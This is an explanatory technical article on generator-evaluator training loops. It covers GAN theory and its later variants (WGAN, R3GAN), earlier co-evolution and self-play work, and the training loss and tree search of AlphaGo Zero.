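# Generator-evaluator training loops: GANs, self-play, and why their builders may not understand the result

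## The two components and the game between them

A generator-evaluator training loop builds an AI system from two parts that improve against each other. The generator produces candidates, such as images, game moves, designs, problems or answers. The evaluator scores them, and training uses those scores to update the generator. The evaluator changes too, either because training updates it directly or because it is a copy of the generator. The best-known cases are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images, and self-play programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. More recently, researchers have trained language models in similar loops, where the model generates problems and answers them, and a separate program checks the answers.

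The people who build such a system write the training loop but not what it produces, which they may understand poorly. Some of this difficulty may come from the loop, and some from neural networks or automated search in general, whose results are also hard to understand when no second component is learning.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel, the position of each piece on a board), the network multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and other numbers come out. The parameters start random, so the first outputs are useless. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the outputs are. Backpropagation calculates, for every parameter at once, how much a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The computer then shifts each parameter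 a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next example.

A network with one parameter shows the arithmetic. Suppose it multiplies its input by *w* and should output 6 when the input is 2. With *w* = 1, the output is 2, the error is 4, and the loss, taken as the squared error, is 16. One correction with a step size of 0.05 moves *w* to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. A second moves *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. After enough steps, *w* is very close to 3, a value nobody entered into the program. Anyone can read this one parameter and see what it does, but in a network with millions of parameters, the same procedure produces millions of unlabeled values that nobody chose.

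Often there is no correct output to compare with. For example, nobody can supply the right twentieth move of a game, but the rules determine who won. Training then uses a reward, a number to increase rather than decrease. The network is now a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its next action, usually by giving each possible action a probability. In the simplest version, training makes every move of a won game slightly more probable and every move of a lost game slightly less. This is crude, since a won game may contain blunders, but over many games the good moves appear more often on the winning side.

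### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

If the evaluator also learns, it needs its own loss, and the simplest choice is the generator's loss with the sign reversed. Training is then a zero-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is another example if a win scores +1, a defeat −1 and a draw 0, because the two players' scores always add up to 0.

Suppose a player picks rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Against that player, rock scores *s* − *p* on average, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. Paper scores *r* − *s*, and scissors scores *p* − *r*. These scores add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive, and an opponent who finds it wins in the long run. All three are zero only when *r*, *p* and *s* are one third each. A player who mixes in equal thirds therefore breaks even on average whatever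 the opponent does, whereas one who always plays rock can lose every round. Choosing the strategy with the least bad worst case is called playing minimax, short for minimising the maximum loss. When both players mix in equal thirds, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and a set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium.

A GAN has an equilibrium too. Ian Goodfellow, who led the work that introduced GANs, explained it to Bauman (2025) in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* by comparing the generator to an artist and the evaluator to an art critic who cares only about realism. At the equilibrium, the artist's faces are perfectly realistic and the critic can do no better than toss a coin over each one. The existence of this equilibrium does not guarantee that two networks making small corrections will ever reach it.

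### Three kinds of loop

Language-model loops have a proposer that sets problems and a solver that answers them, and they are usually not zero-sum. If the proposer earned a reward whenever the solver failed, it would soon set only impossible problems, so designers tend to reward problems of medium difficulty. The table compares the three main arrangements.

| Loop | Who proposes | Who judges | What training updates | What ties the loop to reality |
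|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | The generator network, which turns random numbers into images | The discriminator, a network that estimates whether a sample is real or generated | Both networks, in alternation | A collection of real examples |
| Self-play in a game with fixed rules | The policy, which chooses moves | An opponent (a copy or an earlier version of the policy), with the rules deciding who won | The policy, and the opponent whenever a newer copy replaces it | The rules, which settle what is legal and who has won |
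| Proposer and solver with a checker | The proposer sets a problem and the solver offers an answer | A checker, such as a program that runs the solver's code; the solver's success rate in turn scores the proposer | One role or both, often inside a single language model | The checker's verdict, as far as the checker is correct |

In ordinary training, the whole evaluator stays fixed. A network that learns to name the animal in a photograph is scored against labels that people wrote once, so the same answer earns the same score throughout training and progress is easy to measure. Progress is harder to measure in self-play, because a program playing a copy of itself wins about half of its decisive games whether it is a beginner or a master. The advantage of a changing evaluator is that the test gets harder as the candidates get better.

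In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) tried both arrangements on the problem of finding short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. A good one sorts every possible input in few steps. For inputs of 16 numbers, Bose and Nelson had reached 65 steps in 1962 and conjectured that this was the minimum. Others reached 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and later in 1969 Green found a network of 60 steps, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

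Hillis evolved sorting networks rather than training neural networks. His computer held a population of 65,536 sorting networks, scored each by the share of randomly chosen test inputs it sorted correctly, discarded the worse half, and recombined and mutated the rest. The best result had 65 steps. Hillis thought the runs stalled for two reasons. The population settled on passable designs that it could not improve without first making them worse, and after a few generations nearly every surviving network passed nearly every test, so the scores hardly separated better from worse. He therefore let the tests evolve as well. In a second population, the "parasites", each member was a group of 10 to 20 test inputs, scored by how many the sorting network at the same place on the grid got wrong. When many networks shared a flaw, test groups that exposed it multiplied. The best network from these runs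 had 61 steps.

The moving evaluator produced a network four steps shorter than the fixed evaluator's and one step longer than the best human design. The comparison is a little loose because Hillis reported only the best network from each arrangement, not averages over runs, and the runs with parasites could last tens of thousands of generations, against a maximum of 5,000 for those without. Extra time probably explains little of the difference, since populations under fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations. Hillis also gave the search a head start by beginning with the 32 opening steps that most of the best known networks share.

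### Earlier and later systems

The moving opponent is older than that. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The program looked some moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by adding up weighted features of the board. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features he thought relevant, but the program had to find the weights, including their signs. It learned partly through self-play, in which the opponent is a copy, an earlier version or another role of the same system. One version adjusted its weights after each move while a second kept its weights fixed for the whole game, and when the adjusting version won, the second copied its weights. Good amateurs found the resulting program "tricky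 but beatable". *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported much stronger play, but the program still could not outplay checkers masters. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, combined self-play with a neural network.

For a long time, the evaluator for generated pictures was a person. Soderlund and Blair's *Adversarial Image Generation using Evolution and Deep Learning* lists such systems, starting with Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs" of 1986. A program showed several images, the user picked favourites, and the program bred the next generation from those. It often took several dozen generations to get a pleasing image, so researchers looked for an automatic evaluator.

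Meanwhile, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "artificial curiosity" of 1990 had set two neural networks against each other. As Schmidhuber (2019) describes it, one network generates outputs and the other predicts their effects. The second learns to minimise its prediction error and the first learns to maximise that error, so training steers the first toward outputs whose effects the second cannot yet predict. His "predictability minimization" (PM), from the following year, trains a network to encode data so that a second network cannot guess any element of the code from the others.

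In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained an image generator against a discriminator, and compared the pair to counterfeiters and police who force each other to improve. Goodfellow told Bauman that the idea came from an argument at a going-away party, where fellow students objected that one network was hard enough to train without a second inside its training loop. He went home, adapted code from an earlier project, and got recognisable handwritten digits on the first run. He now grants that the objection had merit, and that this difficulty is much of the reason newer methods have overtaken GANs, though adversarial training is still a component of many image generators.

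### Who had the idea first

Schmidhuber argues that GANs are a special case of artificial curiosity. In this case, the "effect" of an output is 1 if the output belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise. If the set consists of real photographs, the network that predicts effects acts as a discriminator.

The dispute goes back to the anonymous reviews of *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), which NIPS has since made public. One reviewer, whom Goodfellow later identified as Schmidhuber, asked whether "inverse PM" might be a better name for the method. Predictability minimisation (PM) turns structured data into statistically independent codes, whereas a GAN turns independent random numbers into structured data. Goodfellow and colleagues answered that PM gives each network its own objective, designed to make the two compete, whereas the networks in a GAN play a minimax game over a single value. In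 the published paper, they listed three differences. First, competition is the whole training signal in a GAN, but in PM it only regularises a network that has another task. Second, PM compares two single numbers, while a GAN's generator passes an entire image to the discriminator. Third, they wrote that PM is an ordinary minimisation problem, not a minimax game.

Schmidhuber rejects the last point, since PM's encoder maximises the same objective that its predictor minimises. He seems to be right by the definition of minimax. The other two differences do not depend on that point, and Goodfellow wrote in 2017 that he saw no significant connection between PM and GANs. But the review raised only PM and not the 1990 curiosity networks, so the reply to it does not address the stronger claim that Schmidhuber later based on those networks. The general principle of two networks optimising one objective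 in opposite directions does seem older than 2014. The 2014 paper applied it to the imitation of a data set, proved that under idealised conditions the game's only solution is a perfect imitation, and produced images. Whether to call that an application or an invention is a question about credit that mathematics cannot settle.

### Three kinds of understanding

Understanding a system can mean several things. Its builders can explain a choice if they can say why a particular output is good, for instance that a chess move wins a pawn two turns later. They can explain the computation if they can trace how the network gets from its input to that output. They know the system's limits if they can predict where it will fail.

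A person can understand why a system's output is good without understanding the system. A driver who follows her satellite navigator off the motorway and then sees the queue on the bridge ahead understands why the detour was a good choice. She does not know how the device computes a route, or that its map of the next county is years out of date and will one day send her down a farm track.

Hillis's 61-step network allows a different combination, two of the three kinds of understanding, even though an evolving evaluator shaped its design. Anyone with patience can trace it by hand. Its limits can also be checked, because a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts everything, and for 16 inputs there are only 65,536 such sequences. But there may be no better explanation for why a given step compares those two positions and no others than that the networks without it failed a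 test. The two kinds of understanding available here are much harder to get for a GAN's image generator, because its computation is spread over many unlabelled parameters and nobody can try every input.

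## How a GAN trains its generator and discriminator

At the start of training, a GAN's generator produces images that look like television static, and its discriminator cannot tell them from photographs. Training then updates the two networks in turn, following Algorithm 1 in Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper.

### One round of Algorithm 1

The generator turns a list of random numbers *z*, called noise, into an image *G*(*z*). *D*(*x*) is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that an image *x* is real.

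Each round starts with the discriminator. The computer draws a batch of noise lists, turns them into images with the generator, and picks an equal number of real images from the collection. The discriminator rates all of them. A real image scores log *D*(*x*) and a generated image scores log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))), using natural logarithms. Both scores are 0 when the discriminator is certain and right, and they drop steeply when it is confident and wrong. For instance, a real image rated 0.9 scores −0.105, and a real image rated 0.1 scores −2.303. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the average score (one slope for each of the discriminator's parameters), and the computer adjusts the parameters to raise that score. This is ordinary training on labelled examples, except that nobody has to write the labels, because the program records which images it generated. The algorithm allows several discriminator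 updates per round. Goodfellow and colleagues made one, which requires the least computation.

The computer then trains the generator. It generates a new batch of images from fresh noise and has the discriminator rate them, this time keeping the discriminator's parameters fixed. Backpropagation starts at the rating and works back through the discriminator to the image, where it gives each pixel a slope, which is how fast the rating would rise or fall if that pixel became brighter. It then continues back through the generator. Suppose the rating rises by 0.4 per unit of brightness at some pixel, and that pixel brightens by 2 units for each unit added to some generator parameter. The parameter then raises the rating by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per unit through that pixel. Adding up these products over all the pixels gives the parameter's total effect. The computer ends the round by shifting every generator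 parameter in the direction that raises the ratings.

GAN training only works if a small change in the generator's parameters makes a small change in its output. It suits images better than text partly because a pixel can get slightly brighter, while words can't change gradually into other words.

### Real images never reach the generator

Only the discriminator's half of the round uses real images. The generator's loss does not include them, so everything the generator learns about them comes through the discriminator's gradient. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, calls this "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", the training by reward that game programs also use. It is strange because the generator's update uses more than the reward. A game program's update may use only the fact that the program lost, whereas a generator's update includes the direction in which each pixel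 should change to get a better rating. The reward also keeps changing because the discriminator is training too.

Goodfellow adds that this makes GANs resistant to memorising their training images, because the generator cannot copy them directly. It could probably still copy them indirectly, since a discriminator that had memorised particular photographs could steer the generator toward them.

A GAN's builders also never write down what makes an image realistic. They choose the formula for the loss, but the standard of realism is in the discriminator's parameters, which are as hard to read as the generator's and change every round. When a network learns to name animals from fixed labels, its builders can read the labels and the loss that define success, even if they cannot read the network. The GAN builders' ignorance of this standard therefore does seem to come from the training loop.

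### What the generator minimises

Averaging the discriminator's score over all possible images, instead of one batch, gives the value function of the game:

*V*(*D*, *G*) = E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

E stands for an average over real images *x* in the first term and over noise *z* in the second. Training the discriminator raises *V* and training the generator lowers it, so the game is zero-sum.

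To find the best discriminator, hold the generator fixed. Let *p*_data(*x*) be the frequency of image *x* among real images and *p*_g(*x*) its frequency among generated ones. (For images with continuous brightness these are densities, and the algebra is the same.) The image then contributes

*p*_data(*x*) log *D*(*x*) + *p*_g(*x*) log(1 − *D*(*x*))

to *V*. If the discriminator can take any value at *x* without changing its values elsewhere, the largest contribution is where the slope is zero, so that *p*_data/*D* = *p*_g/(1 − *D*). Solving for *D* gives

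*D*\*(*x*) = *p*_data(*x*) / (*p*_data(*x*) + *p*_g(*x*)).

This is the true probability that *x* is real when half of all the images are real.

Substituting *D*\* into *V* leaves a quantity that depends only on the generator. Let *m* be the average of the two distributions, so that *p*_data + *p*_g = 2*m*. Then log *D*\* equals log(*p*_data/*m*) − log 2, and log(1 − *D*\*) equals log(*p*_g/*m*) − log 2. The two −log 2 terms add up to −log 4, and the result is

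*V*(*D*\*, *G*) = −log 4 + KL(*p*_data ‖ *m*) + KL(*p*_g ‖ *m*) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(*p*_data, *p*_g).

KL(*p* ‖ *m*), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over samples from *p*, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each sample is under *p* than under *m*. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the average of the two KL terms. If a fair coin toss decides whether someone sees a real image or a generated one, JSD is the average amount of information the image gives about the result of the toss. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.693, if they never overlap, because the image then reveals the result with certainty. The generator therefore does best when its images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. At that point *V* is −log 4, about −1.386, and the best discriminator rates every image 0.5.

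### An example with two pictures

Suppose there are only two possible pictures, a cat and a dog. Half of the real pictures are cats, but the generator produces the cat 90% of the time.

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency among real pictures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Frequency among generated pictures | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Best discriminator's rating, *D*\* | 0.5/1.4 = 0.357 | 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 |
| Generator's loss for this picture, log(1 − *D*\*) | −0.442 | −1.792 |

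The discriminator gives the dog a high rating because the generator produces dogs so rarely that a dog is probably real. The value of the game is 0.5 × log 0.357 + 0.5 × log 0.833 + 0.9 × (−0.442) + 0.1 × (−1.792), or about −1.183. That is 0.203 above the optimum of −1.386, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is half of that difference, about 0.102 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) A single picture therefore provides about 15% of the information about the coin toss.

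The generator's loss is lower for the dog, so the update makes dogs more frequent. If the frequencies move to 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for dogs before the discriminator changes, the value falls by 0.135. The discriminator then adjusts its ratings to their new best values, 0.385 for the cat and 0.714 for the dog, and the value rises to −1.285. This undoes some of the generator's gain, but the divergence has still halved, to 0.051. When cats and dogs are equally frequent, both ratings are 0.5 and the generator's loss is the same for either picture.

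If the discriminator never adjusted, the generator would get its lowest loss by producing only dogs. This is one way mode collapse can happen, where a generator produces only a small part of the variety it should. The example also simplifies real training by treating the frequencies as directly adjustable. A real generator's parameters change pixels, and the frequencies change only as a result.

### The convergence theorem

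Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches the perfect generator if three conditions hold. Both networks must have enough capacity to represent the functions used in the proof, the discriminator must reach its optimum before every generator update, and each update must make a small improvement to the distribution *p*_g itself. Under these conditions, *V*(*D*\*, *G*) is a convex function of *p*_g, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so small steps downhill end there.

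Real training meets none of these conditions. A network of finite size can produce only some distributions. One update per round leaves the discriminator short of its optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that training it to the optimum every round would take too much computation and would cause overfitting, meaning that the discriminator would learn accidental features of the particular images in the collection.

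The last condition fails because training changes the networks' parameters rather than adjusting probabilities directly. Sampling from each of two distributions half the time blends them equally, but averaging the parameters of two networks that both generate good faces may give a network that generates no faces at all. The bowl shape exists only in the space of distributions, so Goodfellow wrote in 2016 that the results "do not apply" to networks. The 2014 paper acknowledged that there was no guarantee and relied on the good performance of neural networks in practice.

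GAN training looks for a saddle point, whereas ordinary training looks for a minimum. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies GANs as a saddle problem. At a saddle point, *V* is lowest as the generator varies and highest as the discriminator varies. If each network follows its own gradient, the two may circle this point without reaching it.

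### Why the original loss gives weak gradients

A better discriminator would bring training closer to the theorem's conditions, but it would also leave the generator with almost nothing to learn from. The discriminator's last step converts a raw score, which can be any number, to a value between 0 and 1. Under the generator's original loss, log(1 − *D*), the slope with respect to that raw score has size *D*. Early in training, when the images are poor, the discriminator might rate them 0.01. The slope would then be only 0.01, so the generator gets the smallest corrections when its images are worst.

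In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed having the generator minimise −log *D* instead. Both losses fall as the rating rises, so they push the generator in the same direction, and both favour the dog in the example above. But the alternative's slope has size 1 − *D*. At a rating of 0.01, this is 0.99, 99 times as steep as the original loss's slope. At a rating of 0.5, the two slopes are equal.

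With this change, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the Jensen-Shannon result no longer describes what the generator minimises. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that with an optimal discriminator, each update follows the slope of KL(*p*_g ‖ *p*_data) − 2 × JSD. The minus sign is odd because it means that part of the update pushes the generated distribution away from the real one. The KL term is large when the generator makes images that look fake and small when it merely leaves out some kinds of real image. Arjovsky and Bottou took this as the explanation for why GANs make good-looking images but leave out some kinds. Goodfellow's tutorial had already given a reason for doubt, since GANs that minimise a divergence that penalises omissions more than fake-looking images also make sharp images of only a few kinds.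 This seems to support Goodfellow's suspicion that the fault is in the training procedure rather than the divergence.

Arjovsky and Bottou also measured how the gradient changes as the discriminator improves. They trained a DCGAN, a standard design for image GANs, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator's accuracy approached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images were remarkably good. With the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank quickly, in one case by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates. With the −log *D* loss, which was meant to fix weak gradients, the gradient grew and became noisy, and updates based on it made the images noticeably worse.

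Their explanation is geometrical. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 brightness values, so it is a point in a 12,288-dimensional space. If the noise has 100 numbers, the generator can reach only a sheet of at most 100 dimensions inside that space. Real photographs probably occupy a thin region too. Two such sheets barely overlap, just as two curves drawn at random through a room usually miss each other. A discriminator can then separate real from generated images perfectly while its output stays flat on both sheets, which gives the generator no gradient to learn from. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 however close the sheets are, so it is the same for nearly realistic images as for static.

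### The Wasserstein critic

To make near misses count, *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) based the game on a different measure, the earth mover's or Wasserstein distance. If the two distributions are pictured as heaps of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) gives an example with four piles in a row, which hold 3, 2, 1 and 4 shovelfuls and should hold 1, 2, 4 and 3. Moving 2 shovelfuls from the first pile to the second, 2 from the second to the third, and 1 from the fourth to the third takes 5 units of work.

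For the cat and the dog, the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 times the distance between the two pictures, because 0.4 of the generated total has to move from cat to dog. If the two pictures were nearly identical, the Wasserstein distance would be close to zero, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence would still be 0.102, because it depends only on the frequencies.

Arjovsky and colleagues used two parallel lines to show why the Wasserstein distance helps training. The real data lie on one line, the generated data on the other, and a single parameter sets the gap between them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 for every gap except zero, so it gives no direction for closing the gap. The Wasserstein distance equals the width of the gap, so it shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other.

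Checking every possible way to move the earth would take far too long, so the evaluator computes the distance indirectly. It is a network *f* that gives each image a score, and training raises the average score of real images minus the average score of generated ones. Arjovsky and colleagues call this network a critic instead of a discriminator because its score can be any number and is not a probability. The critic's score may not change faster than the image does, so its slope is at most 1. This limit keeps the difference in scores from growing indefinitely and makes the largest possible difference equal to the Wasserstein distance. For a real line at position 0 and a generated line at position 3, the best critic's score drops by 1 for each unit to the right. The lines score 0 and −3, so the difference is 3, the same as the distance between them. The slope would be just as steep if the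 generated line were at 0.3, so the generator's training signal does not weaken with distance.

More training makes the critic's gradient more useful, whereas a thoroughly trained discriminator's gradient disappears. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the critic five updates for each generator update. They also found that the critic's estimate of the distance falls as the images improve. An ordinary GAN's loss tracks image quality poorly, so its builders cannot tell from the training curve whether the generator is improving.

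The rule about slopes was hard to enforce. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight in the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues found that clipping pushed most weights to one limit or the other and produced critics that were too simple. They replaced it with a penalty that grows as the critic's slope, measured at random points between real and generated images, moves away from 1.

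They then trained 200 randomly chosen network designs on small photographs with both the standard GAN loss and their own. They graded the results by Inception score, which rewards images that an existing classifier recognises confidently and that cover many categories. Under their loss, 189 designs scored at least 5, compared with 42 under the standard loss. At a threshold of 7, the counts were 109 and 6. Gulrajani and colleagues chose the range of designs to show where their method works, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other designs. Image quality was similar where they compared the same design under both losses, but their loss could train many more designs.

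### R3GAN

GANs were still known for being difficult, and builders kept adding small tricks that worked, though they poorly understood why. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) set out to remove these tricks in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* Their model, R3GAN, combines two older ideas about the loss.

One approach is to compare images in pairs. An ordinary discriminator scores each image on its own, so a generator can succeed by pushing every image just past a single boundary between real and fake. In R3GAN, the loss depends on the difference between a generated image's score and the score of a real image drawn alongside it, which in effect puts a boundary near every real image.

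The other idea is to penalise any slope in the discriminator, both at real images (the R1 penalty) and at generated ones (R2). Once the generator is perfect, the discriminator should be flat, because any remaining slope would push the generator away from the solution. The penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues instead pulls the slope toward 1, so it keeps pushing even a perfect generator. According to Huang and colleagues, this is why training with it fails to converge.

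Huang and colleagues proved that their paired loss converges with either R1 or R2 alone if the networks start close enough to the solution and take small enough steps. They tested the loss on images made by stacking three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. With both penalties, the paired loss produced all 1,000 combinations and the classic GAN loss produced 693. With R1 alone, training broke down under either loss. These runs failed at the beginning of training, when the networks are far from the solution and the theorem does not apply.

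The stable loss let Huang and colleagues replace StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN design, with more modern networks. They measured progress by FID, which uses a pretrained classifier's representations to compare the statistics of real and generated images. Lower scores are better. In short training runs on portrait photographs, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52, or 12.46 without its tricks. The new loss reduced the latter score only to 11.65, and the modern networks then reduced it to 7.05. Most of the improvement came from the networks, although Huang and colleagues argue that only a stable loss made those networks usable.

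Their main rivals were diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it gradually. This requires running a network many times for each image, while R3GAN runs its network once. The table shows the FID of fully trained models, pairing R3GAN with the best-scoring diffusion model in each of Huang and colleagues' comparisons.

| Data set and image width in pixels | R3GAN | Best diffusion model compared (network runs per image) |
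|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, portraits, 256 | 2.75 | 4.98 (200) |
| FFHQ, portraits, 64 | 1.95 | 2.39 (79) |
| CIFAR-10, photographs in ten categories, 32 | 1.96 | 2.48 (35) |
| ImageNet, photographs in many categories, 32 | 1.27 | 2.87 (1,000) |
| ImageNet, photographs in many categories, 64 | 2.09 | 2.23 (79) |

Some other GANs have a lower FID, but their discriminators contain a classifier trained on ImageNet, and so does FID. Earlier studies with human viewers found that this overlap lowers the score without making the images look better. R3GAN does not use such a classifier. Its images are slightly less varied than those of diffusion models on some data sets. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, its recall, which measures how much of the real variety a generator covers, was 0.59, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models. All of these images are small by current standards. Huang and colleagues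 had not tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating pictures from text, so the results do not show that it could replace the diffusion models people use for those tasks.

### Where adversarial losses are used now

Builders also add the adversarial loss to other methods. Its advantage is clearest when one input has several good answers. In an example from Goodfellow's tutorial, networks predict the next frame in a video of a turning head. A network trained to minimise the average squared error blurred the eyes and nearly erased the ears, because averaging all the positions the head might take gave the lowest expected error. Adding a GAN loss made the prediction sharp, because a discriminator easily classifies a blurred average as fake.

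The same reasoning applies to making diffusion models faster. In distillation, a "student" network learns to make images in one or a few steps that resemble those a trained diffusion model needs dozens of steps to make. A student that only minimises its average error tends to produce blurry images, so developers often add a discriminator that compares its output with real images or with the slower model's images. Some hybrids use an adversarial loss from the start. One of them, DDGAN, is a diffusion model that needs only four network runs per image and has an FID of 3.75 on CIFAR-10 in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

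Complete GANs are still used where data are scarce. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies R3GAN, chosen for its stability, to images of embryos. The paper says R3GAN removes the need for special tricks in setting the initial weights. That is not quite right, because Huang and colleagues removed the normalisation layers that usually keep a network's signals in range and had to scale the initial weights carefully to compensate.

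## How self-play trains a game program

A game's final result gives a program much less to learn from than a GAN's generator gets from its gradients. AlphaGo Zero gets a more detailed training signal by searching ahead before each move and training its network to match what the search finds.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo to play Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Earlier versions began by imitating human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that starts with random parameters and learns only from games against itself.

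### The network and the search

The network's input is a position *s*, which consists of the stones on the board now and at the seven previous turns, plus the colour of the player to move. The earlier turns matter because Go forbids certain repetitions. The network outputs a list *p*, which gives a probability to each of 362 moves, one for every point and one for passing. It also outputs a number *v*, between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss and 1 is a win.

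AlphaGo Zero uses *p* and *v* to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time, rather than just playing the network's most probable move. For each move *a* from a position *s*, the search stores three numbers. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average value of the positions that followed.

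Each exploration, or simulation, starts from the current position. At every step it follows the move with the largest sum

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *U*(*s*, *a*), where *U*(*s*, *a*) = *c*_puct × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √(Σ_b *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

Σ_b *N*(*s*, *b*) is the total number of visits to all moves from *s*, and the constant *c*_puct sets how widely the search explores. *Q* favours moves that have worked well so far. *U* is a bonus for moves to which the network assigns a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries that move and grows slowly while the search tries others.

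A simulation stops at the first position that is new to the search. The network estimates that position's value, *v*, and the search adds it to the average value, *Q*, of every move on the path, as a gain for one player and an equal loss for the other. If the game has ended at that position, the search uses the game's result instead of the network's estimate. During training, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds.

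The search then turns its visit counts into probabilities:

*π*_a = *N*(*s*, *a*)^(1/*τ*) / Σ_b *N*(*s*, *b*)^(1/*τ*).

The temperature *τ* sets how strongly the formula favours the most visited move. At *τ* = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. As *τ* approaches 0, the most visited move gets all the probability.

### One position worked through

Suppose a position has only two legal moves, A and B, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *c*_puct be 1, and let the value for the player choosing between A and B be 0.1 in every position after A and 0.4 in every position after B.

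If the search breaks the initial tie in favour of A, its first three simulations all follow A. A's sum is then 0.1 + 0.303 = 0.403. B's *Q* is still 0 because the search has not tried it, but B's bonus has grown to 0.520, so the fourth simulation follows B and finds the value 0.4. From then on, B gets most of the visits.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability, *p* | 0.7 | 0.3 |
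| Average value found by the search, *Q* | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Visits after 100 simulations, *N* | 20 | 80 |
| Bonus after 100 simulations, *U* | 0.333 | 0.037 |
| Sum, *Q* + *U* | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Training target at *τ* = 1, *π* | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The program stores the position with the search probabilities *π* and, once the game is over, with the result *z*, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then lowers the loss

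*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The first term is the squared error of the network's estimate of the result. In the second, *π*ᵀ log *p* means multiplying each move's search probability by the logarithm of its network probability and adding up the products. With the minus sign, this term is smallest when *p* equals *π*. The last term is regularisation, which discourages overfitting. In it, *θ* is all the network's parameters, ‖*θ*‖² is the sum of their squares, and *c*, set at 0.0001, is the penalty's weight.

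In the example, the second term starts at −(0.2 × log 0.7 + 0.8 × log 0.3), or about 1.035. It reaches its minimum, about 0.500, when the network assigns probabilities of 0.2 to A and 0.8 to B. The network computes a raw score for each move, then converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a move's raw score is *p* − *π*, which is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the update lowers A's score and raises B's.

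The game's result trains the other output, *v*. If *v* was 0.2 and the player lost, the squared error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and the update lowers *v*. The targets for A and B stay the same. The network can therefore learn a good move even from a lost game, because the search has already evaluated that move separately.

These updates compound. If the network learned the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 exactly and the values stayed the same, another 100 simulations would give B 95 visits, so the next target would be 0.95. The same position seldom comes up twice in Go, but the network applies what it learned to similar ones. This process would strengthen a mistake too, since it raises B's probability whether or not the value of 0.4 is correct.

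### Two evaluators

AlphaGo Zero's generator, the network that proposes moves, has two evaluators. The search corrects the network's proposals at each move. The rules of Go score only finished games, but how they score a game does not depend on the network.

The search has little information of its own, but it is usually right more often than the network's first proposal because it applies the network to many later positions, where the consequences of a move are easier to see. For example, it can reveal that a capture loses a larger group of stones four moves later. But if the network misjudges a whole class of positions in the same way, averaging its evaluations doesn't remove the error. Only the final results of games can correct it, and only if such positions come up in self-play. Attackers later exploited a weakness of this sort in KataGo, another Go program trained by self-play.

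At the start of training, both of the network's outputs are close to meaningless, so nearly all the useful information comes from the final scores. The network probably learns to judge positions near the end of the game first, and the search then uses those judgements to evaluate earlier moves.

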